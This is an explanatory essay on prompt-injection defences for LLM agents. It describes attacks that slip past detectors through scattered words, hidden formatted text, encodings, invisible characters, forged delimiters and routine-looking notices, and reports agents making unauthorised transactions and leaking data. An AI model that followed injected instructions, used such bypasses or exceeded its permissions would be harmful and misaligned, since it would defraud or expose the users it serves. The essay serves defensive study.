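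But the detector checks each window separately, while the model reads them all together. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *Prompt Overflow*. For each of four detectors, they took between 890 and 1,510 prompts that the detector had flagged when it read them whole. They then scattered the words of each prompt through a long, harmless text, so that no single window contained enough of the attack to be flagged.

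Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models and IBM's Granite Guardian, which detects toxic language, missed every prompt when the harmless text came from *Pride and Prejudice* and each window held very little of the attack. The second version of Protect AI's detector missed 92.3%. It had missed none when the filler was a single repeated placeholder, so testing it only with artificial padding would have been very misleading.

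Overlapping windows made little difference. They help when an attack straddles the boundary between two windows, because a third window then contains the whole attack. No single window contained a whole scattered attack, and more than 99.5% of the scattered attacks still got past the larger Prompt Guard model.

The tests of how models responded to the prompts are much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of the long prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, and it recognised the malicious request in every one. They counted a refusal as recognition if it referred to the specific request, so this result shows that Gemini could still understand the requests, not that it complied. The cooperative replies came from two "uncensored" models with weak safety training, and the paper prints six representative cases.

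Even those replies are uneven, apparently because scattering the words damaged some of the requests. Asked about Beethoven's ears, one model replied by asking which historical figure the user meant. The other answered a request about antibiotics with remarks on copyright law. None of the models was acting as an agent with tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a scattered instruction would lead to a harmful action. It does show that a document can contain such an instruction even when the check flags none of its windows.

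### Text that appears after the check

The check and the model may also read different versions of the same message. Many e-mails contain both a plain-text version and a formatted one, and nothing forces the two to match. If the e-mail assistant's detector reads the plain version and its model reads the formatted one, a sender can put an instruction in the formatted version and leave the plain one harmless. Formatted text can also contain comments and hidden passages that the user never sees on screen but that remain when a program extracts the text.

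Images and encodings create the same gap. A text detector finds nothing in a scanned letter, because the words appear only when text-recognition software or the model itself reads the image. A sentence written in base64, a common way to encode data as letters and digits, looks like nonsense until a program decodes it. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists base64 and Morse code among the methods attackers use to get forbidden words past a filter. Agents add to the problem because they can decode data themselves. If the assistant runs a program that decodes an attachment, the result enters the model's context as tool output, after any check on the attachment.

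Sometimes the detector never receives the document. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models, can first send attachments to the detector Model Armor, but not if the attachment is only a link, exceeds the 4 MB limit, or fails to decode. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* explains that the program blocks such requests by default, but a developer can change one setting to let these attachments through unscanned. A developer might well do that after a few complaints about blocked files.

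### The order of a safer design

A program should finish all its text conversions before the check. This order matters more than the choice of detector.

1. Normalise the input. The program extracts the text from markup, files and images, decodes it once, and converts the characters to a standard form. It removes invisible characters that have no legitimate use in that field.
2. Refuse what it cannot normalise, such as a damaged file, an unknown encoding, or a link whose contents it has not fetched.
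3. Limit the length to what the detector can judge in one piece, measured in the detector's own tokens.
4. Check the text, and continue only if the check finished and found nothing. An error or a skipped check counts as a refusal.
5. Pass exactly the checked text to the model. The program should not fetch the page again, go back to the original file, or decode anything further.

"Once" in step 1 follows MITRE's warning against decoding the same input twice, because the second pass can reveal dangerous text that was never checked. Removing characters, by contrast, may take several passes. AWS found that when a commonly recommended Java cleaning function removed one invisible character, the halves left on either side could join to form a new one. AWS's corrected version repeats the cleaning until the text stops changing.

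The length limit comes after normalisation because converting characters can make a text longer. One Arabic character, for example, becomes 18 in a widely used standard form. A rough limit on file size before step 1 is still sensible, to stop enormous attachments from overloading the program.

For step 5, the program can store a fingerprint of the checked text and compare it with the text about to go in the prompt. This will catch a later change that reintroduces the original file, but not a difference between tokenisers, which occurs inside the detector and the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends testing that both treat invisible and look-alike characters the same way. It also recommends comparing the original with the normalised text and logging any characters lost, since an invoice with hundreds of invisible characters deserves attention even if the cleaned version is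 harmless.

Zhou and colleagues use "view alignment" for the rule that the model receives only content the detector has inspected. For scattered attacks, the detector must also have judged that content as a whole, so step 3 doesn't simply divide a long text into windows.

### What this costs in other languages

Removing every unusual character can damage emoji and non-English text. Indic scripts use an invisible joiner to control how letters combine, and Persian spelling regularly uses an invisible non-joiner, which is also one of the characters in Graves's hidden encodings. Many emoji depend on joiners too. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, and AWS notes that removing these turns them into plain black flags. A black flag hardly matters in an invoice, but a misspelt Persian name might.

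Graves suggests that filters look for the patterns that hidden messages use rather than for whole categories of characters. In one encoding, a 12-letter instruction took 96 invisible characters, whereas ordinary spelling uses them one at a time. A program could allow a single joiner between two letters of a script that needs it and reject long runs of invisible characters. To catch look-alike letters, it could flag words that mix Latin and Cyrillic. Converting every Cyrillic letter to its Latin look-alike would make a Russian e-mail unreadable.

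Standard normalisation can't replace these rules. NFKC converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it leaves tag characters and Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged. It can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 10² into 102. A developer who can't accept this could give the model a more lightly normalised text, run the detector on both that exact text and the NFKC version, and block the input if either looks like an attack.

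Detectors may also be worse in languages other than English, even when they receive the right text. The preview documentation for Microsoft's service described it as optimised for English and advised users to submit mainly English text. A developer with Persian-speaking users needs to measure the detector's error rates on Persian mail.

### What this costs for long documents

A strict length limit will annoy users with long documents. If the e-mail assistant's detector has a 512-token window, the assistant must refuse a 20,000-token lease that its model could have read at once. A detector with a larger window can accept the lease but may add cost and delay to every message.

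Scanning in windows takes little compute, but it can block many harmless documents. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and the errors are independent, it will block 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of harmless documents with 40 windows. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure may be lower, but an error rate that seems acceptable for short messages can still make an agent useless for leases. Zhou and colleagues expect training the detector on scattered attacks to raise false positives on long harmless texts, which could make this problem worse.

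They propose adding up the suspicion scores of neighbouring windows instead of using only the highest score. In their example, three adjacent windows each scored about 0.32, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. After subtracting the normal level for harmless text, the three scores added up to 0.628, and the detector would have blocked the prompt. However, this is a single example, with the attack split across adjacent windows, and they leave open whether the method would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

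Some jobs don't require the model to read the whole document at once. To find the rent and the notice period in a lease, the program can give each checked window to the model in a separate call, with no tools, and accept only an amount or a number of months. Words scattered across 40 windows then never appear together in one prompt. The model could still return the wrong rent, and this approach doesn't work for questions that depend on how distant clauses relate to each other.

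## Letting one detector decide, and testing it on known attacks

A detector can give the wrong label even when it reads exactly the same text as the model, but many developers let it decide alone whether an input is safe. If it labels a document as safe, the agent reads the document and acts on it with all its usual permissions. Developers often choose a detector because it scored well on a public collection of known attacks.

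Like a keyword filter, this design assumes that future attacks will resemble known ones, so an attacker can try new wordings until one passes. It also assumes that a small error rate means few errors, which is false when an agent reads many documents and almost all of them are harmless.

### What a detector learns

Most detectors are small language models fine-tuned on two sets of examples, one harmless and one hostile. The detector gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and training moves the scores towards 1 for attacks and towards 0 for harmless text. The detector learns whatever features happen to separate the two sets, without being given a definition of prompt injection.

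Those features depend on where the examples came from. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, takes its injections from three public datasets and a set of templates. One of the datasets supplied 8,423 of the 9,225 public examples, or 91%. Its harmless examples come from four public collections of instructions and questions for chatbots, which GPT-4o-mini paraphrased. Some datasets are also very small. The deepset collection, which *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses for one of its tests, has 546 training examples and 116 test examples.

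A detector trained on such examples may learn the style of a dataset instead of what makes a text an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which a large share of the features were shortcuts of this kind. The e-mail assistant's detector would also have trouble because ordinary mail, such as a letter from a landlord, is full of instructions and rarely looks like a question to a chatbot.

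### Where the threshold sits

The program blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose the e-mail assistant's detector scores four messages as follows.

| Message | Score | Blocked at 0.5? | Blocked at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack copied from a blog | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| A security newsletter that quotes the attack | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| The same attack, reworded as a colleague's request | 0.64 | Yes | No |
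| The plumber's invoice | 0.08 | No | No |

The lower threshold blocks the newsletter, and the higher one lets the reworded attack through. No threshold gets all four right, because the newsletter scores higher than the reworded attack. A better detector would reduce such overlaps, but moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed attacks, or the reverse.

Careful developers set a detector's threshold by measuring false positives. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. The organisers used an existing test set and 300 synthetic e-mails to set each detector's threshold so that it blocked less than 5% of harmless text. In a later analysis, they raised two of the thresholds to 0.99 and saw no false positives on the synthetic e-mails. With only 300 e-mails, the true false-positive rate could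 still be about 1%.

### A million documents and a hundred attacks

A detector with a false positive rate of only 1% can still raise mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of all inputs that are hostile, is low. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents a month, 100 of them hostile. The detector catches 90% of attacks, so it raises 90 correct alarms. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which adds 9,999 false alarms. The security team receives 10,089 alarms, of which about 0.9% are real.

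If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *d*.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
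| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A perfect detection rate would barely change the team's workload. Even with one false positive in 10,000 documents, more than half the alarms would be false.

Published tests can make this problem hard to see, because in many of them the share of attacks is far higher than in real traffic. If half the test documents were hostile, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The true base rate is usually unknown, and 100 in a million is only an illustration. A chatbot on a public website might receive many more attacks. If 1% of its messages were hostile, nearly half the alarms would be real, making the detector much more useful there than in a private mailbox.

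### From false alarms to a disabled check

At three minutes per alarm, the team in this example would need about 504 hours a month to review every alarm, and would read about 111 harmless documents for each attack it found. Few teams have that much time. If the program blocks flagged documents without a review, users lose nearly 10,000 harmless documents a month.

The developers will probably raise the threshold, exempt the senders who complain most, or turn the check off, all of which help attackers. A higher threshold lets through attacks that the detector used to catch, and an attacker who steals an exempted sender's account can avoid the check. The published detection rate then no longer describes the system in use.

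AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* warns that vague definitions of forbidden topics produce false positives, which erode trust and lead teams to weaken or disable the filters. It recommends logging blocked content so that teams can study the errors. For prompt injection, however, it advises blocking even low-confidence matches, because a successful attack could do great harm. That could be right for an agent that moves money and reads few documents. For the company with a million documents, it would add to the many false alarms, so developers should measure the false positive rate on their own traffic before they follow this advice.

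### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough evidence against relying on known attacks is in *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

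Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack. Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and the program keeps the most promising results. For the fourth, they held a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four follow the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, and revising the best attempts. For each defence, they ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

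They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. The static attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive figures are for the search attack, which had up to 800 tries per scenario. The agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

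| Defence | How it works | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
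| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model. Data Sentinel checks whether a text makes a model forget a secret key. The attackers got past it and made the agent's model do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy.

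PIGuard is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. It stopped every copy of the benchmark's fixed attack, yet the search attack succeeded against it in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so a static test was enough to reveal their weakness.

PIGuard was also the most resistant of the four detectors, but the agent completed only 39% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence, even though its designers had aimed to reduce over-blocking. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would hold if the detectors were tuned to a practical false positive rate.

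Many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, which helps explain why the detectors failed. One presented the harmful action as a record-keeping step that company policy required. Real companies send notices like this all the time, so a detector that sees only the text cannot block the fake ones without also blocking many real ones.

The success rate also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe more attempts would raise these figures, but did not test this.

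### Scores, computing power and the authors' reply

One could object that the attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and their search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether a rewording had come closer to passing. Someone who e-mails a stranger's assistant gets no such score and may never learn what the assistant did.

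Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. A defence can legitimately rely on attacks requiring too much computation, as encryption does, but they think one that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours does not offer that kind of security. They leave it to future work to find out how little computation such attacks need.

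Their data partly address the objection about effort. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful search attacks on the four detectors took a median of 21 to 46 attempts, compared with 13 without a defence. Attackers may also be able to get detector scores in practice, because Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are available to download. An attacker can run a copy and test attacks on it without sending anything to the victim.

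The human contest is further evidence, since nobody told the participants which defences they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it combines the successes of many people, and the best individual succeeded in 75%. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, which a real attacker usually could not.

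The reply is convincing for a developer deciding whether a detector can be the only barrier. It is less helpful for estimating how many attacks will succeed next month, which depends on how much effort attackers make and how much they can see. Developers can influence both by keeping detector scores out of error messages, limiting how many messages one sender can submit, and investigating accounts that trigger repeated alarms.

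### Why a second detector adds less than it seems

Developers often respond to a detector's misses by adding another detector. If each of the two misses 10% of attacks, multiplying the rates to predict that 1% will pass both is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that an attack that passes one detector is no more likely than any other to pass the second. If both detectors miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through.

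Detectors tend to miss the same attacks because they have learned from similar examples and because some attacks are hard for all of them. We can check this with data from Abdelnabi and colleagues, who ran several detectors on 25,323 contest submissions that had made the assistant's model try to send an e-mail. One detector classifies text, and the others are versions of TaskTracker, which checks a language model's internal activity for signs that a document has distracted the model from its task. The right-hand column below shows the product of the separate miss rates.

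| Detectors combined | Attacks that all of them missed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 1.1% |

All three detectors missed the same attack about four times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. Misses by the text classifier and the older TaskTracker, which work in different ways, were close to independent. Misses by the two versions of TaskTracker were not, so a developer who adds a second detector should choose one of a different type.

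These were existing attacks, and most were designed to beat only one defence at a time. An attacker facing two detectors can look for texts that both miss, and a text that resembles ordinary office mail is a good candidate. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined, though they give no separate figures for this.

Combining defences did help in the contest. In one scenario, the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and the attacker also had to extract a figure from another e-mail. Of the teams that tried it, 31.8% got past the best single defence and 16.6% got past all the defences at once. In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody beat the full stack protecting that model. That phase was shorter and had fewer participants, and the organisers had changed several defences together, so it is not clear which change mattered most. The contestants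 also lacked the detector scores available to Nasr's search attack. More layers seem to stop more attackers, but a well-equipped one may still get through.

False alarms also accumulate. If the company with a million documents adds a second, independent detector with the same error rates and blocks whatever either one flags, it catches 99 attacks instead of 90, but its false alarms rise from 9,999 to about 19,900. If it blocks only what both flag, it has about 100 false alarms but catches only 81 attacks. These figures again assume independence, so the developer has to measure how the detectors perform together.

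### When the judge is a language model

Some developers use a general-purpose language model as the detector, asking this judge whether the text contains an attack. In the contest, the judge caught 99.4% of the first phase's attacks, compared with 60% to 68% for two versions of the text classifier. Teams that eventually beat the judge needed an average of 506 attempts, compared with 89 for the classifier, though a few teams with very high counts affect these averages. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that a judge costs much more to run.

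But the judge also reads the attacker's text, and instructions in that text can influence its answer. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that used the same small model as the agent, Vicuna-7B. It flagged 34% of ordinary attacks but none of those optimised to make it answer "No". The contest's judge was far harder to mislead, but it missed 3.5% of attacks in the second phase, up from 0.6% in the first.

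A separate model makes the attacker's task harder because one text has to mislead two different models, but it is not a complete solution. Zhan and colleagues also tested Protect AI's trained detector, which shares no model with the agent, and its detection rate fell from 61% to between 1% and 10%.

Developers can at least limit what a misled judge can do by giving it no tools and having the program accept only "safe" or "attack" as its answer, with anything else treated as an attack. An attacker who controls the judge can then get a wrong label but cannot make it take any action. It also helps to include the user's request in the judge's input. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector should consider whether an instruction is addressed to the user or to the assistant, and whether the user requested the proposed action. The judge cannot determine the latter from an e-mail alone.

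### Tests that never faced the defence

A test can use sophisticated attacks and still be static. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a non-adaptive test in which researchers optimise attacks against an undefended model, then add the defence and see whether the same attacks still work. These attacks may be much stronger than a fixed template, but they weren't designed to get past the defence being tested.

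Zhan and colleagues tested a filter meant to catch the strings of gibberish that automated attacks often produce. It blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. When they optimised the strings without regard to the filter, attacks succeeded 24% of the time on an agent using Vicuna-7B and 22% on one using Llama3-8B. When they also optimised the strings to look more natural, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. The filter caught none of the ordinary attacks, which were written in normal prose.

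Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested, which were three detectors, four changes to the agent's input, and extra training of the model. Without defences, ordinary attacks had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent, so the Llama agent was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks with a defence than to ordinary attacks without one.

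The study was limited to 100 test cases and two small models, and the attackers had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defences. Zhan and colleagues did not test combined defences or measure how much the defences hindered harmless users. Nasr and colleagues later found similar failures in larger models, using attacks that mostly needed no access to the internals.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two ways, which can make test reports hard to compare. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "defence-adaptive" if they know how the defence works and "iterative-adaptive" if they can try attacks repeatedly and learn from the results. Testers should report which kind they used, because an attacker can be one without being the other.

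### Half a million attempts on an e-mail assistant

LLMail-Inject shows how much a test's result depends on what the testers count. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025, using 208,095 different texts. To succeed, an e-mail had to reach the assistant's model, pass the defences, and make the model send a specific message to a specific address. Participants learned which of these steps each attempt had completed but could not see what the model wrote. They knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked.

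In the scenario described above, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did, though fewer than 1% of all submissions in the first phase completed every step. A developer who saw only the second figure might conclude that the assistant was safe. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer to report the share of teams that succeed, since the rate per attempt mostly reflects how often people fail while they learn.

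Nasr's contest shows the same weakness in rates per attempt. In one scenario, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the Prompt Guard detector than without it for five of six models. Attackers may have worked harder on the defended version or practised on the undefended one first. The detector itself is unlikely to have helped them.

In LLMail-Inject, the detectors flagged about half of the submissions that reached the model. Of the flagged submissions, 19% made the model try to send an e-mail, compared with 4% of the others. Many participants apparently got past the detectors by weakening their instructions so much that the model ignored them. A test of the detectors alone would have counted these submissions as successful attacks and made the detectors look worse than they were.

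The contest also shows how quickly test data can become outdated. The text classifier's original version detected 60% of attacks from the first phase and 43% from the second, and an updated version detected 49% from the second. In earlier agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks had succeeded against GPT-5, a model from August 2025. In the contest, 22.8% of attacks succeeded against it, although the contestants had never tested them on that model. Most of the earlier benchmarks contained between 100 and 1,000 attacks made from templates, while the contest's entries came from hundreds of people.

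### Thousands of copies of a few tricks

A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily more varied. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes a study by He and colleagues that compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated attack tools that train a language model to write injections. The researchers ran both tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then used the successful attacks to train that model to resist injection.

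PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33%. But the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. The most successful of three new attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. To test their explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the attacks by technique and estimate how well the techniques found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this estimate stopped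 improving early in the run.

The evidence for the general pattern is thin. There were only 40 test tasks, so the main result is a difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, for a total of four settings. PISmith's collection did worse in three of them, but apart from the main result, the differences were only one or two tasks. Zorz notes that simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model in all 40 tasks. Because both collections stopped gaining new techniques early, repetition explains why thousands of extra attacks might not help, but not why they would make the agent worse.

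The study is about training agents, but duplicates can also distort a test of a detector. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks. Of these, 950 are rewordings of one trick, and the remaining 50 use 10 others. A detector that recognises only the common trick will score 95%, though it misses 10 of the 11 tricks.

Public datasets contain this kind of repetition. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one published attack set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string added at the end. It introduced a replacement set with 850 different requests. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the variety of techniques alongside the success rate, which most earlier tools for prompt injection did not do.

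### What a sound test reports

A sound test measures the detector as the developer will use it. The developer fixes the threshold in advance, then counts false positives on harmless text from the agent's own traffic, which should include awkward cases such as policy notices and newsletters about security. *Confidently Wrong* describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, sets the threshold at a low false positive rate, and tests the detector on a dataset it was not trained on. For the contest data, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the attacks by team and phase, because a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets.

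Attackers who know the defence should then try to break the whole agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they often know its weaknesses best, and make it easy for others to attack. Automated attacks are also useful, but someone has to read the results. In one experiment, an attacking model learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, so the score was not evidence about the defence.

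A report on the e-mail assistant might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.97, fixed before the test |
| Harmless mail | 12 of 20,000 real messages blocked (0.06%) |
| Known attacks | 70% detected on average across 20 techniques, but under 10% for three of them |
| Expected alarms at 100 attacks per million messages | About 670, of which 70 are real |
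| Testers who knew the design | 6 of 10 succeeded within 500 attempts each |
| What those testers could see | Whether the assistant acted, but no detector scores |
| Harmless tasks completed | 84% without the detector, 81% with it |

This is less impressive than a single figure of 99%, but the developer can use it to see where the detector is weak and what problems it will cause. The assistant also needs other protection, since most of the informed testers got through. If all ten had failed, the result would only have shown that these ten people could not break the assistant in 500 attempts, because no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is secure.

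### What a detector is still good for

Detectors stop many attacks from people who copy known methods or give up quickly. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant's model return exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, and the defences flagged about 21,400 of them. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful but limited, and recommend them only as part of a broader defence.

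A safer design treats the detector's score as one piece of evidence. The program can block a document with a high score. If the score is middling, the program might let the agent summarise the document but ask the user before the agent does anything hard to undo. A low score should not give the document extra permissions, because an adaptive attacker will aim for a low score.

The developer can also reduce false alarms by acting on the score only when the agent is about to do something risky. Suppose the agent reads only 20,000 of the company's million documents just before trying to send something outside the company, and that all 100 hostile documents are among them. If the program consults the score only in these cases, the same detector produces 199 false alarms and 90 real ones, so 31% of the alarms are real instead of 0.9%. This check misses attacks that don't need the agent to send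 anything, such as a document that makes it give its user a false summary.

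## Asking the model to ignore instructions in the data

A developer can ask the agent's model to treat fetched text only as information, instead of screening the text with a detector. The simplest way is to say in the system prompt that e-mails are data and that the assistant must not follow instructions it finds in them. Developers can also mark the e-mail, repeat the user's request after it, or choose a model trained to give outside text less authority.

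These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and training has made a large difference in the newest models. But relying on them as a security boundary is a mistake, because it assumes the model will ignore an attacker's instructions no matter how the attacker words them.

### Four ways to put the boundary in the prompt

Warning the model in its system prompt to ignore instructions in the data makes it less likely to follow them, because training has made models responsive to their system prompts. If a stranger's e-mail asks the assistant to forward the user's bank statements, the model might return a tool call to do so in 30 out of 100 runs without the warning, and in only 3 with it. But nothing enforces the warning, and the e-mail also influences how likely the model is to return that call. Always picking the most likely next token doesn't help, because the e-mail still affects which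 token that is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, gives an idea of how much a written rule can help. The tests placed agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but did not involve prompt injection. When OpenAI added a policy to the agents' instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it), although OpenAI had trained the model to follow such policies.

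Delimiters show the model where outside text begins and ends. For example, the program can put each e-mail between XML tags, and the developer can explain in the system prompt that everything between them is data. A sender might imitate the closing tag to make the rest of the message seem to come from the developer. The program can prevent this by removing such tags from the message or by using a new random tag each time. Wang and colleagues describe a defence that varies the prompt's format for this reason. But the tags are only more text for the model to read, and a message that stays inside them can still influence the model.

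Spotlighting marks the outside text throughout. For example, the program can replace every space in an e-mail with a rare symbol. A forged closing tag then achieves little, because the words after it still have the symbol between them. The marking also helps with long documents, where the opening tag may be thousands of words back. But the model has to understand the marked words to summarise them, so they can still affect what it does next.

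Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Wang and colleagues note that models tend to favour recent or authoritative-sounding instructions, and the repetition makes the user's request the most recent one. In an agent, the next tool result will come after the repeated request, so the program has to add the request again in every cycle.

All four add little overhead. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, sandwiching added about 5% to the running time and 7% to the input text, while delimiters and a warning added almost nothing. The agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. But the security gains were negligible, and in the adaptive tests described earlier, attackers beat spotlighting and sandwiching in at least 95% of scenarios.

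### Training the model to rank its sources

Companies that build models also train them to rank instructions by source. The system prompt usually ranks highest, then the user, then anything a tool returns. A training example might pair a request to summarise a document with a document that contains a different instruction. One method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a response that summarises the document over one that follows the instruction inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in documents.

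OpenAI generates many of its examples with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red and a set of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish their original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. OpenAI has used these attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, and found that the training did not make GPT-5.6 Sol less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

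An early version of GPT-Red discovered a technique called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on similar attacks greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and GPT-5.1 had almost no resistance to a technique that its developers had not yet found.

The model learns to rank sources, but nothing enforces that ranking, so attackers can look for text that the model mistakes for a higher-ranking source. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI testing company Gray Swan, warns in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that attackers now use long, code-like passages to do this.

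### An invoice that the agent has to use

Suppose the e-mail assistant gains a tool for paying bills, and its user asks it to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The tool needs an amount and an account number, which are both in the invoice. The assistant cannot ignore the invoice's text, because the user has asked it to act on that text.

A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like the plumber's but has the fraudster's account number on it. The number is a false claim, not an instruction, so the warning in the system prompt does not apply. Delimiters and spotlighting correctly mark the number as coming from outside, but they would mark the plumber's real number the same way. Sandwiching repeats the user's request to pay the invoice, which is what the fraudster wants. A model trained to rank its sources has no conflict to resolve, since the user wants to pay and the invoice only supplies the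 details.

The fraudster could also invent a prerequisite, such as a rule that customers must confirm their details on a website before the firm can accept payment. The model may treat this as a normal step in the job. Some honest firms do require registration, and some change banks.

A stricter warning that forbids the assistant to use any details from e-mails would stop it from paying the invoice at all. A warning to be suspicious of new bank details may catch some fraud, but it will also delay some honest payments. Training can teach a model common signs of fraud, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists fraudulent payment instructions among the scenarios OpenAI tested. But even a perfectly obedient model can't tell whose account it is from an unfamiliar account number alone. It needs another source, such as a record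 of the account the user paid last time. Careful human clerks also check invoices against another source, by calling the supplier on a number they already have.

Wang and colleagues included such attacks in AgentPI, their benchmark for tasks in which the agent must rely on what it reads. In one type of attack, the agent calls the right tool but fills in the wrong value, such as a fraudulent account number. In another, the user gives the agent a condition to check and the attacker supplies a false fact about it. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay the plumber only if the work is finished, and the attacker might send an e-mail falsely saying that it is.

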